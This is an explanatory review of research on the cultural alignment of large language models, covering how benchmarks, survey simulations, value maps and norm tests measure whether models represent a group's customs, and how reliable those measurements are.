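# Cultural alignment of large language models: can a model represent what a national or ethnic group would do in everyday situations?

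## What does it mean for a model to represent a group's culture?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. People ask these models how to address a mother-in-law or whether to accept a second helping, and a good reply often depends on where they live. Cultural alignment is the degree to which a model's answers match those of a specified human group, such as Indonesians or Singapore's Malays. A close match does not imply that the group's customs are good, since a model may perfectly match a group on a custom that many of the group's own members would like to end. Research on the subject has grown quickly. In March 2026, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive for computational research on language, for "culture" and "cultural" and found more than 700 papers from the last two years (*CultureMINE*, 2026).

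One example illustrates most of the distinctions in this research. At a birthday party in Indonesia, a guest hands the host a wrapped present, which the host can open at once or set aside. The scene comes from CultureLens, a set of test questions that Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, built from the country pages of the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs hosted by the Australian broadcaster SBS. The relevant entry in the Cultural Atlas's *Indonesian Culture* is a single line to the effect that Indonesians do not open gifts straight away, so CultureLens treats setting the present aside as the correct answer.

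### Four questions about one present

One could ask a model at least four things about this scene, and different evidence would settle each of them.

| Kind of question | Applied to the present | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural fact | Is it customary in Indonesia to wait before opening a gift? | A reliable reference work, or a count of what hosts do |
| Value | How much does modesty matter? | Indonesians' answers to a questionnaire |
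| Social norm | How acceptable is it to open the present now? | Indonesians' ratings of the act |
| Action | What does the host do? | Observation of hosts, or their own reports |

(Modesty is only an illustration. Arif and colleagues attached no value to the Indonesian scene, though they did to others: a Thai one, about a colleague whose project plan contains several errors, carries the value of interpersonal conformity.)

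A model can do well on one row and badly on the next. For example, it may describe a custom correctly but fail to apply it when giving advice. A question about custom makes the topic explicit, but when a user asks only what to do with a present, the model has to infer that a custom applies and that it outweighs any reasons for opening the box. The form of the question also matters, because a model given two options only has to recognise the local one, while in a free reply it has to produce it.

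The link between values and actions is even looser, because the same value can support different actions. Modesty could lead a host to set the present aside to avoid looking greedy, or to open a small gift warmly in front of everyone so that the giver feels no shame about it. *CCBENCH* (2026), a test of cultural competence built on health questions, treats values and behavioural norms separately and links each norm to one or more values. In its Afghan example, the norm that a person may hesitate to ask questions is linked to two values.

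People's general values only weakly predicted their priorities in concrete situations in a study by Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a standard questionnaire covering ten basic values, then ranked the values that mattered to them in specific situations. A person's questionnaire profile predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this weakness may be noise, since a language model translated the participants' chosen values into the questionnaire's ten categories. But priorities also shifted with the topic. Participants ranked conformity above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but put self-direction well above conformity in questions about personal life choices.

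People from different cultures can also give the same answer for different reasons. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared about the accuracy of what people read, while the one from China cared about public safety and social order. So a model that gives a group's typical answer doesn't establish that it represents the group's typical reasons.

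People also show a gap between the values they state and the values they act on. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the values that ten models and 47 Americans professed on a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tested six models and found that the size of the gap varies with the culture and the topic. A survey of what Indonesians value is therefore weak evidence about what an Indonesian host does with a present, even when no model is involved.

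Published results seldom cover more than one of these abilities. Chakraborty and colleagues sorted more than 375 papers by the cultural capability they address and identified nine, including factual knowledge, the prediction of survey answers, and behaviour in line with a culture's values. Of the papers that propose a way to improve a system, 82% target exactly one capability, as do 94% of those that propose a way to evaluate a system. They warn that gains on one capability do not automatically transfer to another. The meaning of a claim that a model "understands" a culture therefore depends on which of the nine capabilities was tested.

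### What people do, approve of and would choose themselves

The question of what the host does can mean several things. Researchers on norms distinguish how other people actually behave (descriptive norms), what those people approve of (injunctive norms), and the standard a person holds privately (personal norms). *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (2025) builds this distinction into a mathematical model of behaviour. Most Indonesian hosts might wait to open a present, even though most would tell an interviewer that opening it immediately is fine, and one host might open it immediately because the guest is an impatient sister. The paper also cites evidence from the Swiss COVID-19 vaccination campaign that these norms can change separately. The tone of the media mainly shaped what people thought others approved of, while what they thought others did followed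 the actual vaccination figures.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes two older cases in which people's own attitudes differed widely from their beliefs about others, or their behavior from their norms. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A model trained on what people write about their society might well learn the 50% figure, which accurately describes what the landlords believed about each other. One trained on what individuals report about themselves would give a figure near 100%, which accurately describes their own stated willingness. In the second case, the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving at the time, carefully avoided receiving gifts and hunted alone so that they would not have to share. An observer who counted gifts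 would have found hardly any and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, even though they were acting this way to avoid the obligations that norm imposed.

This is why the encyclopedia entry distinguishes a social norm from both a pattern of behaviour and a belief about right and wrong. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is nearly universal, but it isn't a social norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever they expected of others.

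The wording of a test's questions determines which of these things it measures. Yao and colleagues had participants answer each question twice, once for themselves and once for what they believed their community expects. The two sets of answers were similar but not identical. When models played members of the same communities, their answers were closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal views in nearly every culture tested. This is consistent with models learning mostly the publicly visible version of a culture.

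The line in the Cultural Atlas belongs to another category, the documented norm. This is a custom as described in a reference work, which researchers use as the correct answer where nobody has measured behaviour. The line gives no percentage, and it is unclear whether it reports what Indonesians do or what they approve of. It seems to be written for outsiders, since the same page explains the Indonesian sense of time by comparing it with the Australian one. Anthropologists would call it a thin description, which records from outside that people of a certain kind behave in a certain way, whereas a thick description also includes the people's own account of why. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) bring this distinction into the field in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*.

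Documented norms can also become outdated. A columnist in The Weekender (2026), a Jakarta Post publication, describes people showing off the gifts they have received on Instagram, and contrasts this with traditions that forbid opening a gift in public out of respect for the giver. This is one writer's impression, and neither the column nor the Cultural Atlas measures the typical local choice, meaning the action that most Indonesian hosts would take today.

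### With and without the country's name

A model's default profile is the set of answers it gives when the prompt names no country or group. For example, a prompt might ask what a host should do when a guest hands over a wrapped present. If the prompt also says that the party takes place in Indonesia, the reply is a conditioned answer. Most of the studies that Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed rely on some comparison of this kind. A typical prompt asks whether people in a certain country believe it is justifiable to claim government benefits without being entitled to them, and the researchers change the country's name.

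The two kinds of answer support different conclusions. If the default reply is to open the present, the model leans away from the Indonesian custom, which matters to an Indonesian user who never thinks to mention the country. The model may still be able to give the local answer. Adilazuarda and colleagues point out that default answers in general can reveal a bias but cannot prove that a model would fail if asked properly.

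Describing a group's customs also differs from endorsing them. "Most hosts there set the present aside" is a description, "set it aside" is advice, and "opening it would be rude" is the model's own judgement. The difference matters little for a birthday present but a great deal for a custom about whom a daughter may marry, which a model could describe accurately while declining to recommend it. Ethicists make the same distinction between descriptive and normative morality, and Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, found that research on language models often overlooks it.

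Common test designs further blur the difference between portraying a group's views and holding them. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) told models to answer as a person of a specific region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, then compared each reply with that of a real survey respondent who fitted the description. The model speaks in the first person about views it is only portraying. Telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or group is called cultural prompting. A good score under cultural prompting is evidence of skilled portrayal, but it tells us little about what the model would advise without an assigned role.

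### Where a model's answer comes from

A custom can enter a model's answer at three points. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. If the hosts of most birthday parties in the collection open their presents in front of the guests, the model learns to predict that, without anyone writing a rule about presents. The mix of languages in the collection differs considerably between models. Of the older models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested in 2024, LLaMA-2 had learned mainly from English text, mT0 from a more balanced set of languages, and AceGPT was LLaMA-2 with further training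 on Arabic and English.

In post-training, which comes next, developers train the model on instructions, preferences and reasoning tasks. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of requests with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model learns to produce replies that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the model on the comparisons without using a second model to score replies. People who write the examples or rank the replies can pass on some of their own manners to the model, though rankings convey these imprecisely. Yao and colleagues studied users' reasons for preferring one reply over another in conversations about values and controversial subjects. Users mentioned agreement with their values in only 11.4% of comments,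 compared with 55.7% for helpfulness.

The prompt comes last. It is the text the model receives as input when it answers, and it can name a country, assign a role, state a norm or include documents retrieved by a search system. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effects last only while the text remains in the input.

### What researchers have meant by "culture"

Anthropologists have produced hundreds of definitions of culture. Many go back to Edward Tylor, who in 1871 described it as a whole made up of the knowledge, belief, art, morals, law, custom and other habits of a society's members. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) treats culture as a shared system of meanings, values and practices within a group. Liu and colleagues emphasize interaction, describing culture as the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that arise and change as people in a society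 deal with one another.

Little of this appears in the experiments. Adilazuarda and colleagues read more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. In practice, a paper's data set determines what it counts as culture. A paper that tests knowledge of food uses food as its proxy for culture, and one that uses the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, uses survey answers. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 well-known benchmarks and concluded that most treat culture either as knowledge (facts a model can recall) or as preference (attitudes a survey can collect). Fewer treat it as something people enact in a situation, which is the sense needed for the example of the host with the present.

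Definitions of alignment depend on the same choices. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) defines a model as aligned with a group if it reproduces the distribution of opinions within the group, including disagreements. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects to using opinion surveys at all, arguing that what a group acknowledges as its culture usually cuts across class and education, so survey statistics fail to capture it. This objection is strong for heritage and shared references but seems weaker for everyday conduct, where the question is what people of different classes and education do.

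Most work on values and norms takes the country as its unit, largely for convenience. International surveys sample by country, and guides such as the Cultural Atlas are organized by country, so researchers who choose countries already have reference answers to compare a model's answers with. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), a study of nine countries, justifies its choice only by noting that this is the norm in the literature. Across the field as a whole, however, Adilazuarda and colleagues found that papers used language as a proxy for culture almost as often as region, with 37 of 90 papers using region, 35 language and 17 both.

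Using geography or language as a proxy for culture can badly misrepresent a group. One benchmark criticised in *Hire Your Anthropologist!* puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another treats Arabic as equivalent to "Middle Eastern culture".

Few studies look at an ethnic group's own culture. Many studies of language models cover ethnicity, race and religion, but Adilazuarda and colleagues note that these mostly examine how models stereotype a group, and seldom the group's customs. They add that the categories follow Western debates about diversity, so caste, for example, rarely appears. Yao and colleagues' Singapore sample is an exception because it covers several ethnic groups within one country. Models simulating Singaporeans matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than members of smaller groups such as Eurasians.

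Gift customs in Indonesia show how a country label can hide differences between groups. According to the Cultural Atlas, Chinese Indonesians may decline a gift two or three times before accepting it and admire elaborate wrapping in red and gold. Gifts for Muslim Indonesians should contain no alcohol or pork, and those for Hindu Indonesians no leather. The line about not opening gifts immediately is not limited to any group, and it is unclear from the page whether the groups share this custom or whether possible differences were never checked.

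## How is cultural alignment measured?

Researchers measure cultural alignment by asking a model a question and comparing its reply with a reference answer from the group. The main study designs differ in where the reference answer comes from and in how they treat a reply that is close to it but doesn't match, so the same model can look well aligned under one design and badly aligned under another.

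### Simulating survey respondents

The most literal approach is to have a model answer a survey as a person who has already taken it. AlKhamissi and colleagues took 30 questions from the World Values Survey and chose 303 respondents each from Egypt and the United States, matching each Egyptian with an American who had the same demographic traits apart from region. They assigned each respondent's six traits to their models and worded each question in four ways. They collected five replies to each wording, took the most frequent reply as the model's answer, and compared it with the real respondent's answer.

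The hard score is the share of the model's answers that match the respondents' answers exactly. The soft score gives partial credit when the options have a natural order:

soft score = 1 − (distance between the two answers) ÷ (number of options − 1)

Suppose a question about happiness offers four options, from 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy), and a respondent chose 2. A model that answers 2 gets a hard score and a soft score of 1. If it answers 3, its hard score is 0 and its soft score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If it answers 4, its soft score falls to 0.33. Where the options have no order, or the respondent said "don't know", only an exact match earns credit.

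A model can get a high soft score by giving the same answer every time. If respondents are spread evenly over the four options, a model that always answers "quite happy" gets an average soft score of 0.67 but a hard score of only 0.25. The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. Compared against the Egyptian answers, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than AceGPT on the soft score but lower on the hard score.

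The best achievable score is also unclear, because six traits don't determine a person's opinions. If six of ten respondents with identical descriptions give one answer and four give another, no single answer can match more than 60% of them. AlKhamissi and colleagues also left out cases where an Egyptian and the American counterpart had answered identically. This makes the score more sensitive to differences between the two countries, but the score no longer measures how well the model matches Egyptians overall.

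### Comparing whole distributions of answers

People in a country usually disagree on a question, so a single answer cannot represent them all. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the probability that a model assigns to each answer option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. Its data set, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey.

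Their similarity measure is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) gives the formula for this distance. It first averages the two distributions to get a midpoint, m. For each distribution p, it then adds up p × log(p/m) over the options, which measures how far p is from m. The distance is the square root of the average of these two sums. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

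One of the questions was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If we treat these as the only two options, the midpoint between the model and the Americans is about 21.3% for the economy. The divergence from this midpoint is 0.267 for the model and 0.145 for the Americans. The average of the two is 0.206, and its square root is 0.45. Subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.55. The same calculation gives a similarity of 0.22 for Russia. A country's overall similarity to the model is the average over all questions.

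The measure penalises a model for being too certain. If a country is split 60 to 40 and a model puts all its probability on the majority's answer, the similarity is only 0.51. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained with human feedback tend to spread their probability less evenly than models that have only been pretrained, so a low similarity may reflect overconfidence more than an error about the majority view. A design that checks only the majority answer would miss this overconfidence. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that models can match the majority's choice while failing to match how divided people are. It also found that people agree with each other least when they judge scenarios from their own country, which is an argument against giving each country one correct answer.

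Jensen-Shannon distance also ignores the order of the options, as *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose everyone in a country answers "agree strongly" to the statement that men make better business executives than women. A model that always answers "agree" and a model that always answers "disagree strongly" would both get a similarity of 0. The Wasserstein distance, an alternative, accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale, so it would favour the model that answers "agree".

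Averaging over thousands of questions can hide large errors on individual questions. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would respond, its answers became more similar to Russian answers overall. But when the question was whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable, the probability the model gave to "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians had given that answer.

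### Placing a model on a map of values

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed a map that plots each country's values on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance of diversity. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used this map to measure how far a model's position is from those of 107 countries and territories.

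The map rests on ten survey questions. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the most important aims for the country, and the qualities that children should learn at home. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of answers along which respondents differ most. People in secular societies, for instance, tend to put less emphasis on both religion and authority and to accept abortion more readily, so one axis can summarise several questions. The two strongest combinations become the axes, after a rescaling that makes them fit the published map:

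x = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

y = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

Tao and colleagues asked a model the ten questions, telling it to answer as "an average human being", then repeated them with nine similar descriptions in place of that phrase. They converted the answers into a point using the same weights as for people's answers. The score is the straight-line distance between this point and a country's average. For example, a model at (2, 1) is √(3² + 1.5²) = 3.35 from a country at (−1, −0.5). GPT-4o's default answers were 0.20 from Finland's average and 4.10 from Jordan's.

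A short distance between a model and a country on the map is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model could disagree with a country on several questions and still be placed at the same point. The country's point is also an average, so it doesn't show how much people within the country disagree. Only one of the ten questions, the one about petitions, asks what a person has done, and the rest ask about feelings or beliefs. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict what it does in everyday conversations, even though people's survey answers correlate with some of their behaviour. The map is still in use, and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) applied the same questions and rescaling to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

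### Tests of knowledge and norms

Other researchers have written questions specifically for models, with an answer key. Three widely used tests are *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), *CulturalBench* (2024) and *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024).

| Test | Sample item | Size and coverage | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | What is a common snack for preschool children in Indonesia? | About 52,600 question-answer pairs, 16 countries or regions, 13 languages | Answers from five local people |
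| CulturalBench | What utensils do the Chinese usually use? | 1,696 questions, 45 regions | Human authors, with five people checking each question |
| NormAd | At a friend's dinner party, Michael empties his plate to show that he enjoyed the meal. Is this acceptable? (In Egypt: no) | About 2,600 stories, 75 countries | Etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas |

BLEnD comes in two formats. In the short-answer format, a reply is correct if any of the five local people gave it, even if only one did. In the multiple-choice format, the correct option is the most popular local answer, and the wrong options are answers from other countries. Myung and colleagues removed questions from this format if all five people answered differently. The multiple-choice version therefore mainly tests whether a model can tell one country's habits from another's, on questions where the locals agree to some extent.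 Across BLEnD as a whole, the most popular answer to a question had an average of 3.16 of five votes, so agreement was far from complete.

Sixteen models tested in 2024 averaged 79.22% on short-answer questions about the United States in English and 12.18% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 33 language-culture pairs and opened it to competing teams. On the new short-answer sets, the highest-ranked team averaged 59.5%, the same as the baseline, an older OpenAI model called GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's scores ranged from 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic to 85.2% for Singapore in English.

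Models lose some points because of how they word their answers. Ousidhoum and colleagues require a reply to match a listed answer exactly, after allowing for synonyms, accents and word endings. They chose this rule because an answer that is close in meaning can still be culturally wrong, such as "cake" when people actually eat croissants for breakfast. However, the rule also means that a correct answer in unexpected words counts as an error.

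On the hard version of CulturalBench, the leading models of 2024 scored between 28.7% and 61.5%, compared with 92.4% for people. Models did badly on questions with several correct answers, such as the one about Chinese utensils, where they tended to choose only one. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) points out that CulturalBench always includes the country in the prompt. The test therefore doesn't measure which culture a model's answers reflect when no country is named.

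NormAd varies how much the prompt reveals about the relevant social norm. A model judges whether a character's action is acceptable given just a country's name, a broad value, or the specific rule, such as that guests should leave a little food on the plate. With the rule in the prompt, the task is close to reading comprehension. The often-quoted human accuracy of 95.6% comes from this easiest condition. Two graduate students judged 480 stories with the rules provided, so the figure doesn't measure how well people know the etiquette of 75 countries.

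The scores for models given only a country's name are also easy to misread, because some stories are labeled "neutral". In one of these, Alex offers some of his lunch to a friend who arrives unexpectedly. The story comes with the rule that one may compliment the food whatever one thinks of it. This rule has nothing to do with sharing lunch, so the correct answer is "neutral". But a model given only the word "Mexico" cannot infer which rule came with the story, and the sensible answer that sharing lunch is fine counts as wrong.

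Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, measured the effect on a corrected release of 2,615 stories. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.8% when given the rule and 65.3% when given only the country, and GPT-5.6 scored 89.5% and 55.9%. With only the country, Gemini got none of the 797 neutral stories right, so its score works out to about 94% on the other 1,818. Its lower overall score therefore comes mostly from stories that a model can't reasonably answer from the country alone, not from mediocre knowledge of etiquette. The neutral stories may also help explain an odd result in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, where GPT-5's score fell from 59.19% to 53.74% when the prompt named the country.

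Singh and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether a model can detect that a norm applies and whether it can detect that an action follows the norm. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.15 on the first and 0.88 on the second when it was given only the country's name.

### Grading free answers

People rarely give a chatbot a list of options, so some designs let the model write its own reply. In CultureLens, the source of the Indonesian birthday scene, models answer 9,261 such scenarios both by choosing between two options and by writing their own advice. Arif and colleagues had two other language models grade the written advice as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the norm documented in the Cultural Atlas. Only fully aligned replies count towards the score. A reply that recommends setting the present aside among colleagues but opening it among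 close friends might well earn no credit, even though an Indonesian could find it the more sensible advice.

To check the graders, three people labelled a sample of replies using the same information as the grading models. Their labels agreed with the two models' labels about 86% and 87% of the time. The models were stricter than the people, since people accepted 96% of the replies that a model had labelled aligned. This supports the claim that the graders can recognise a reply that follows the norm they are given. The check doesn't test whether the norm itself is accurate.

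The two-option scores should be compared with how a model scores when the prompt names no country, rather than with 50%. The three models that Arif and colleagues tested chose the documented option in 70% to 78% of scenarios even without a country, presumably because many local norms match what a model would recommend anywhere. Knowledge of a country may therefore contribute little to a score of 80% when the prompt names it.

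People from the country being studied can also grade a model's free answers. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, gave GPT-4o the plots of films from China, India, Iran and the United States, and asked it to write down the social norms involved. People from each country did the same, and other people from that country rated all the norms. The model's norms were about as accurate as the human ones, but raters from all four countries found them less specific to their culture. A test that scored only accuracy would have missed this difference, because a norm shared nearly everywhere, such as helping one's family, would count as accurate for almost any country.

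### Scoring the size and pattern of differences

All the designs so far score a model on one country at a time, or average such scores, which can obscure whether the model knows how countries differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios are, from −2.5 to 2.5. It asks models to estimate each society's average rating and compares their estimates with the survey averages.

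Each scenario has two separate scores. The first measures the size of the differences between societies by dividing the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio below 1 is called compression and means that the model makes societies look more alike than they are. The second measures the pattern of the differences, using the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies. This correlation is high when the model correctly identifies which societies are more accepting.

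The following invented example shows why both are needed. Five societies have rated the same scenario, and two models have estimated the ratings.

| Society | Survey average | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| **Size (ratio of standard deviations)** | | **0.4** | **1.0** |
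| **Pattern (correlation)** | | **1.0** | **0.0** |

Model X ranks the societies correctly but estimates differences less than half as large as the real ones. Someone who relied on it would know that society A is the strictest, but would underestimate how badly people there might react to the behaviour. Model Y's estimates vary by exactly the right amount, but it assigns them to the wrong societies, so its advice about society D would be worse than no advice.

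Average error, the more common measure, would not separate these problems. Model Y is off by 0.8 points on average, while a model that rated every society 0 would be off by only 0.6 and look better, despite capturing none of the differences between societies. Size and pattern, however, do not detect a uniform shift in the ratings. A model that added a full point to every survey average would score a perfect 1.0 on both while making all five societies look far too permissive. Eriksson and colleagues report this overall shift as a third figure. The four models they tested compressed the differences to less than half their measured size.

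### Which designs test action?

Most of these designs do not test whether a model can represent what people would do. Survey simulation, GlobalOpinionQA and the cultural map test whether a model reproduces the values and opinions people state to an interviewer. BLEnD and CulturalBench test cultural facts, although BLEnD comes fairly close to testing behaviour because local people report what people around them commonly eat, play or celebrate. In NormAd and the 90-society survey, the model judges or estimates how acceptable an act is.

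Only CultureLens asks the model about an action, namely what the host should do with the present, but it takes its correct answers from a reference work. None of the designs compares a model's answers with observations of what people in a society do.

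## How reliable are these measurements?

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Tests of cultural alignment can be unreliable because a model may change its answer when a researcher rewords the question. They can also be invalid, since even a consistent answer is weak evidence of alignment if the reference answer misdescribes the group.

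### Noise on the map of values

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad put the ten questions behind the cultural map to twelve models, from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 down to small models with a few billion weights. They introduced each question in 30 ways, using ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. They also repeated one wording ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that control the element of chance in a model's replies. For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

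noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation, and the spread between models is calculated from each model's average answer. If the ratio is above 1, asking a model the question once can't reliably distinguish it from the group average.

When Mistral-7B rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, its answers had a standard deviation of 2.26 across repeats and 3.74 across wordings. Together these are 3.16 times the standard deviation of the models' average answers, which was 1.90. With so much variation across wordings, one could report almost any level of religiosity for this model by choosing the wording.

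The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%). Three more pairs have no ratio because the model refused to answer. Adding the two kinds of noise is a cautious choice. If we treat them as independent and take the square root of the sum of their squares, Mistral-7B's ratio falls to 2.30 and GPT-4o-mini's ratio for national pride falls from 1.18 to 0.86, so some of the 49 pairs would no longer exceed 1. Nine of the twelve models are small, and their median ratio was 1.05, compared with 0.46 for the three commercial models. But a larger model isn't always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, and GPT-4o-mini's on only two.

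Even a model with a ratio below 1 can often change its answer when a question is reworded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of 0.57 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, yet 25 of 29 rewordings changed its answer. The ratio was low because these changes were modest compared with the large differences between models on this question.

Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. For comparison, Tao and colleagues, whose map this study replicates, measured a distance of 4.10 units between GPT-4o and Jordan.

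The general direction of the models' answers holds up despite these problems. Ten models answered enough questions to have a position on the map, and under the neutral tone all ten were in the half that emphasises self-expression, including models from China and Europe. Their exact positions are much less reliable, as is any claim that a model is closer to one country than to its neighbours. Two other models have no position because Llama3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B refused the one about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that countries differ most on such questions, so safety training can remove the answers that the map most depends on.

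The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, not between human societies. If countries' averages on a question have a standard deviation of 2 points and models' averages have one of 0.5, a model with 1 point of noise gets a ratio of 2 and fails, even though its answers are steady enough to tell a strict country from a permissive one. Conversely, when models differ widely on a question but countries hardly differ, a model can pass even though its answers are too noisy to tell countries apart. The ratio also depends on which models are in the group, since adding one with unusual answers lowers it for all the others. It therefore shows whether we can tell models apart, but we need to compare the noise with the spread between societies to know whether we can match models to them.

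### Stability, extrapolation and steering

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind survey-based evaluations on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The study first tested stability, using 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered. It reversed the order of the options or asked models for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, and these format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. In a second test, models rated job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect for letters that differed in long-term orientation (0.77) but almost none for those that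 differed in attitude to hierarchy (0.015). These results show that noise in a model's answers can obscure differences between countries. They don't show that models are less consistent than people, because people's survey answers also depend on format and the study didn't test people with the same changes.

Extrapolation is the assumption that a model aligned with a culture on a few issues will be aligned with it on others. Khan and colleagues had models answer a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions. They then regrouped the countries using fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the new groups matched the original ones barely better than chance. Survey data from real people in the same countries gave a similar result, which suggests that a handful of questions is an unreliable basis for describing any culture,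 whether people or models answer them.

Steerability is the assumption that a prompt can make a model represent a given culture. The researchers found that, with a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues' 2024 study, the distance between models' and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the answers of different countries. With a prompt that software had optimised on example answers, it was 1.94 times that average. By this measure, the answers of people from another country are typically closer to Indonesians' answers than those of a model told to answer as an Indonesian.

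These ratios may exaggerate the failure. The human figures are probably national averages, which can fall between two options, while a model has to pick one. If a country averages 2.5 on a four-point question, the nearest answers, 2 and 3, are both 0.17 away on the scale from 0 to 1. That is more than the 0.114 that typically separates countries. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows that the results depend heavily on the prompt.

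Khan and colleagues then showed that a single design choice can easily produce a striking result. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they made the model choose on a four-point scale without a neutral option. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison. They recommend that researchers register their designs in advance, but say their results don't show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

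Later work suggests that the order of the answer options affects results more than the wording of the question. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model kept to its most common answer across different versions of a question. When the question was paraphrased, consistency was 0.94 for questions of fact and 0.89 for questions about values and opinions. When the options were reordered, it was only 0.49 and 0.33. Tests of cultural facts are therefore somewhat more consistent than value surveys, but either kind of test is hard to trust if it uses only one order of options.

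Answers to questions about concrete choices also seem more stable than answers to questionnaires. When Huang and colleagues reworded their prompts in five ways, scores varied by 9.3% on the values questionnaire but only 2.5% on decisions in everyday dilemmas. This is encouraging for measuring what a model would do with the wrapped present, although the model could still consistently make the wrong choice for Indonesia.

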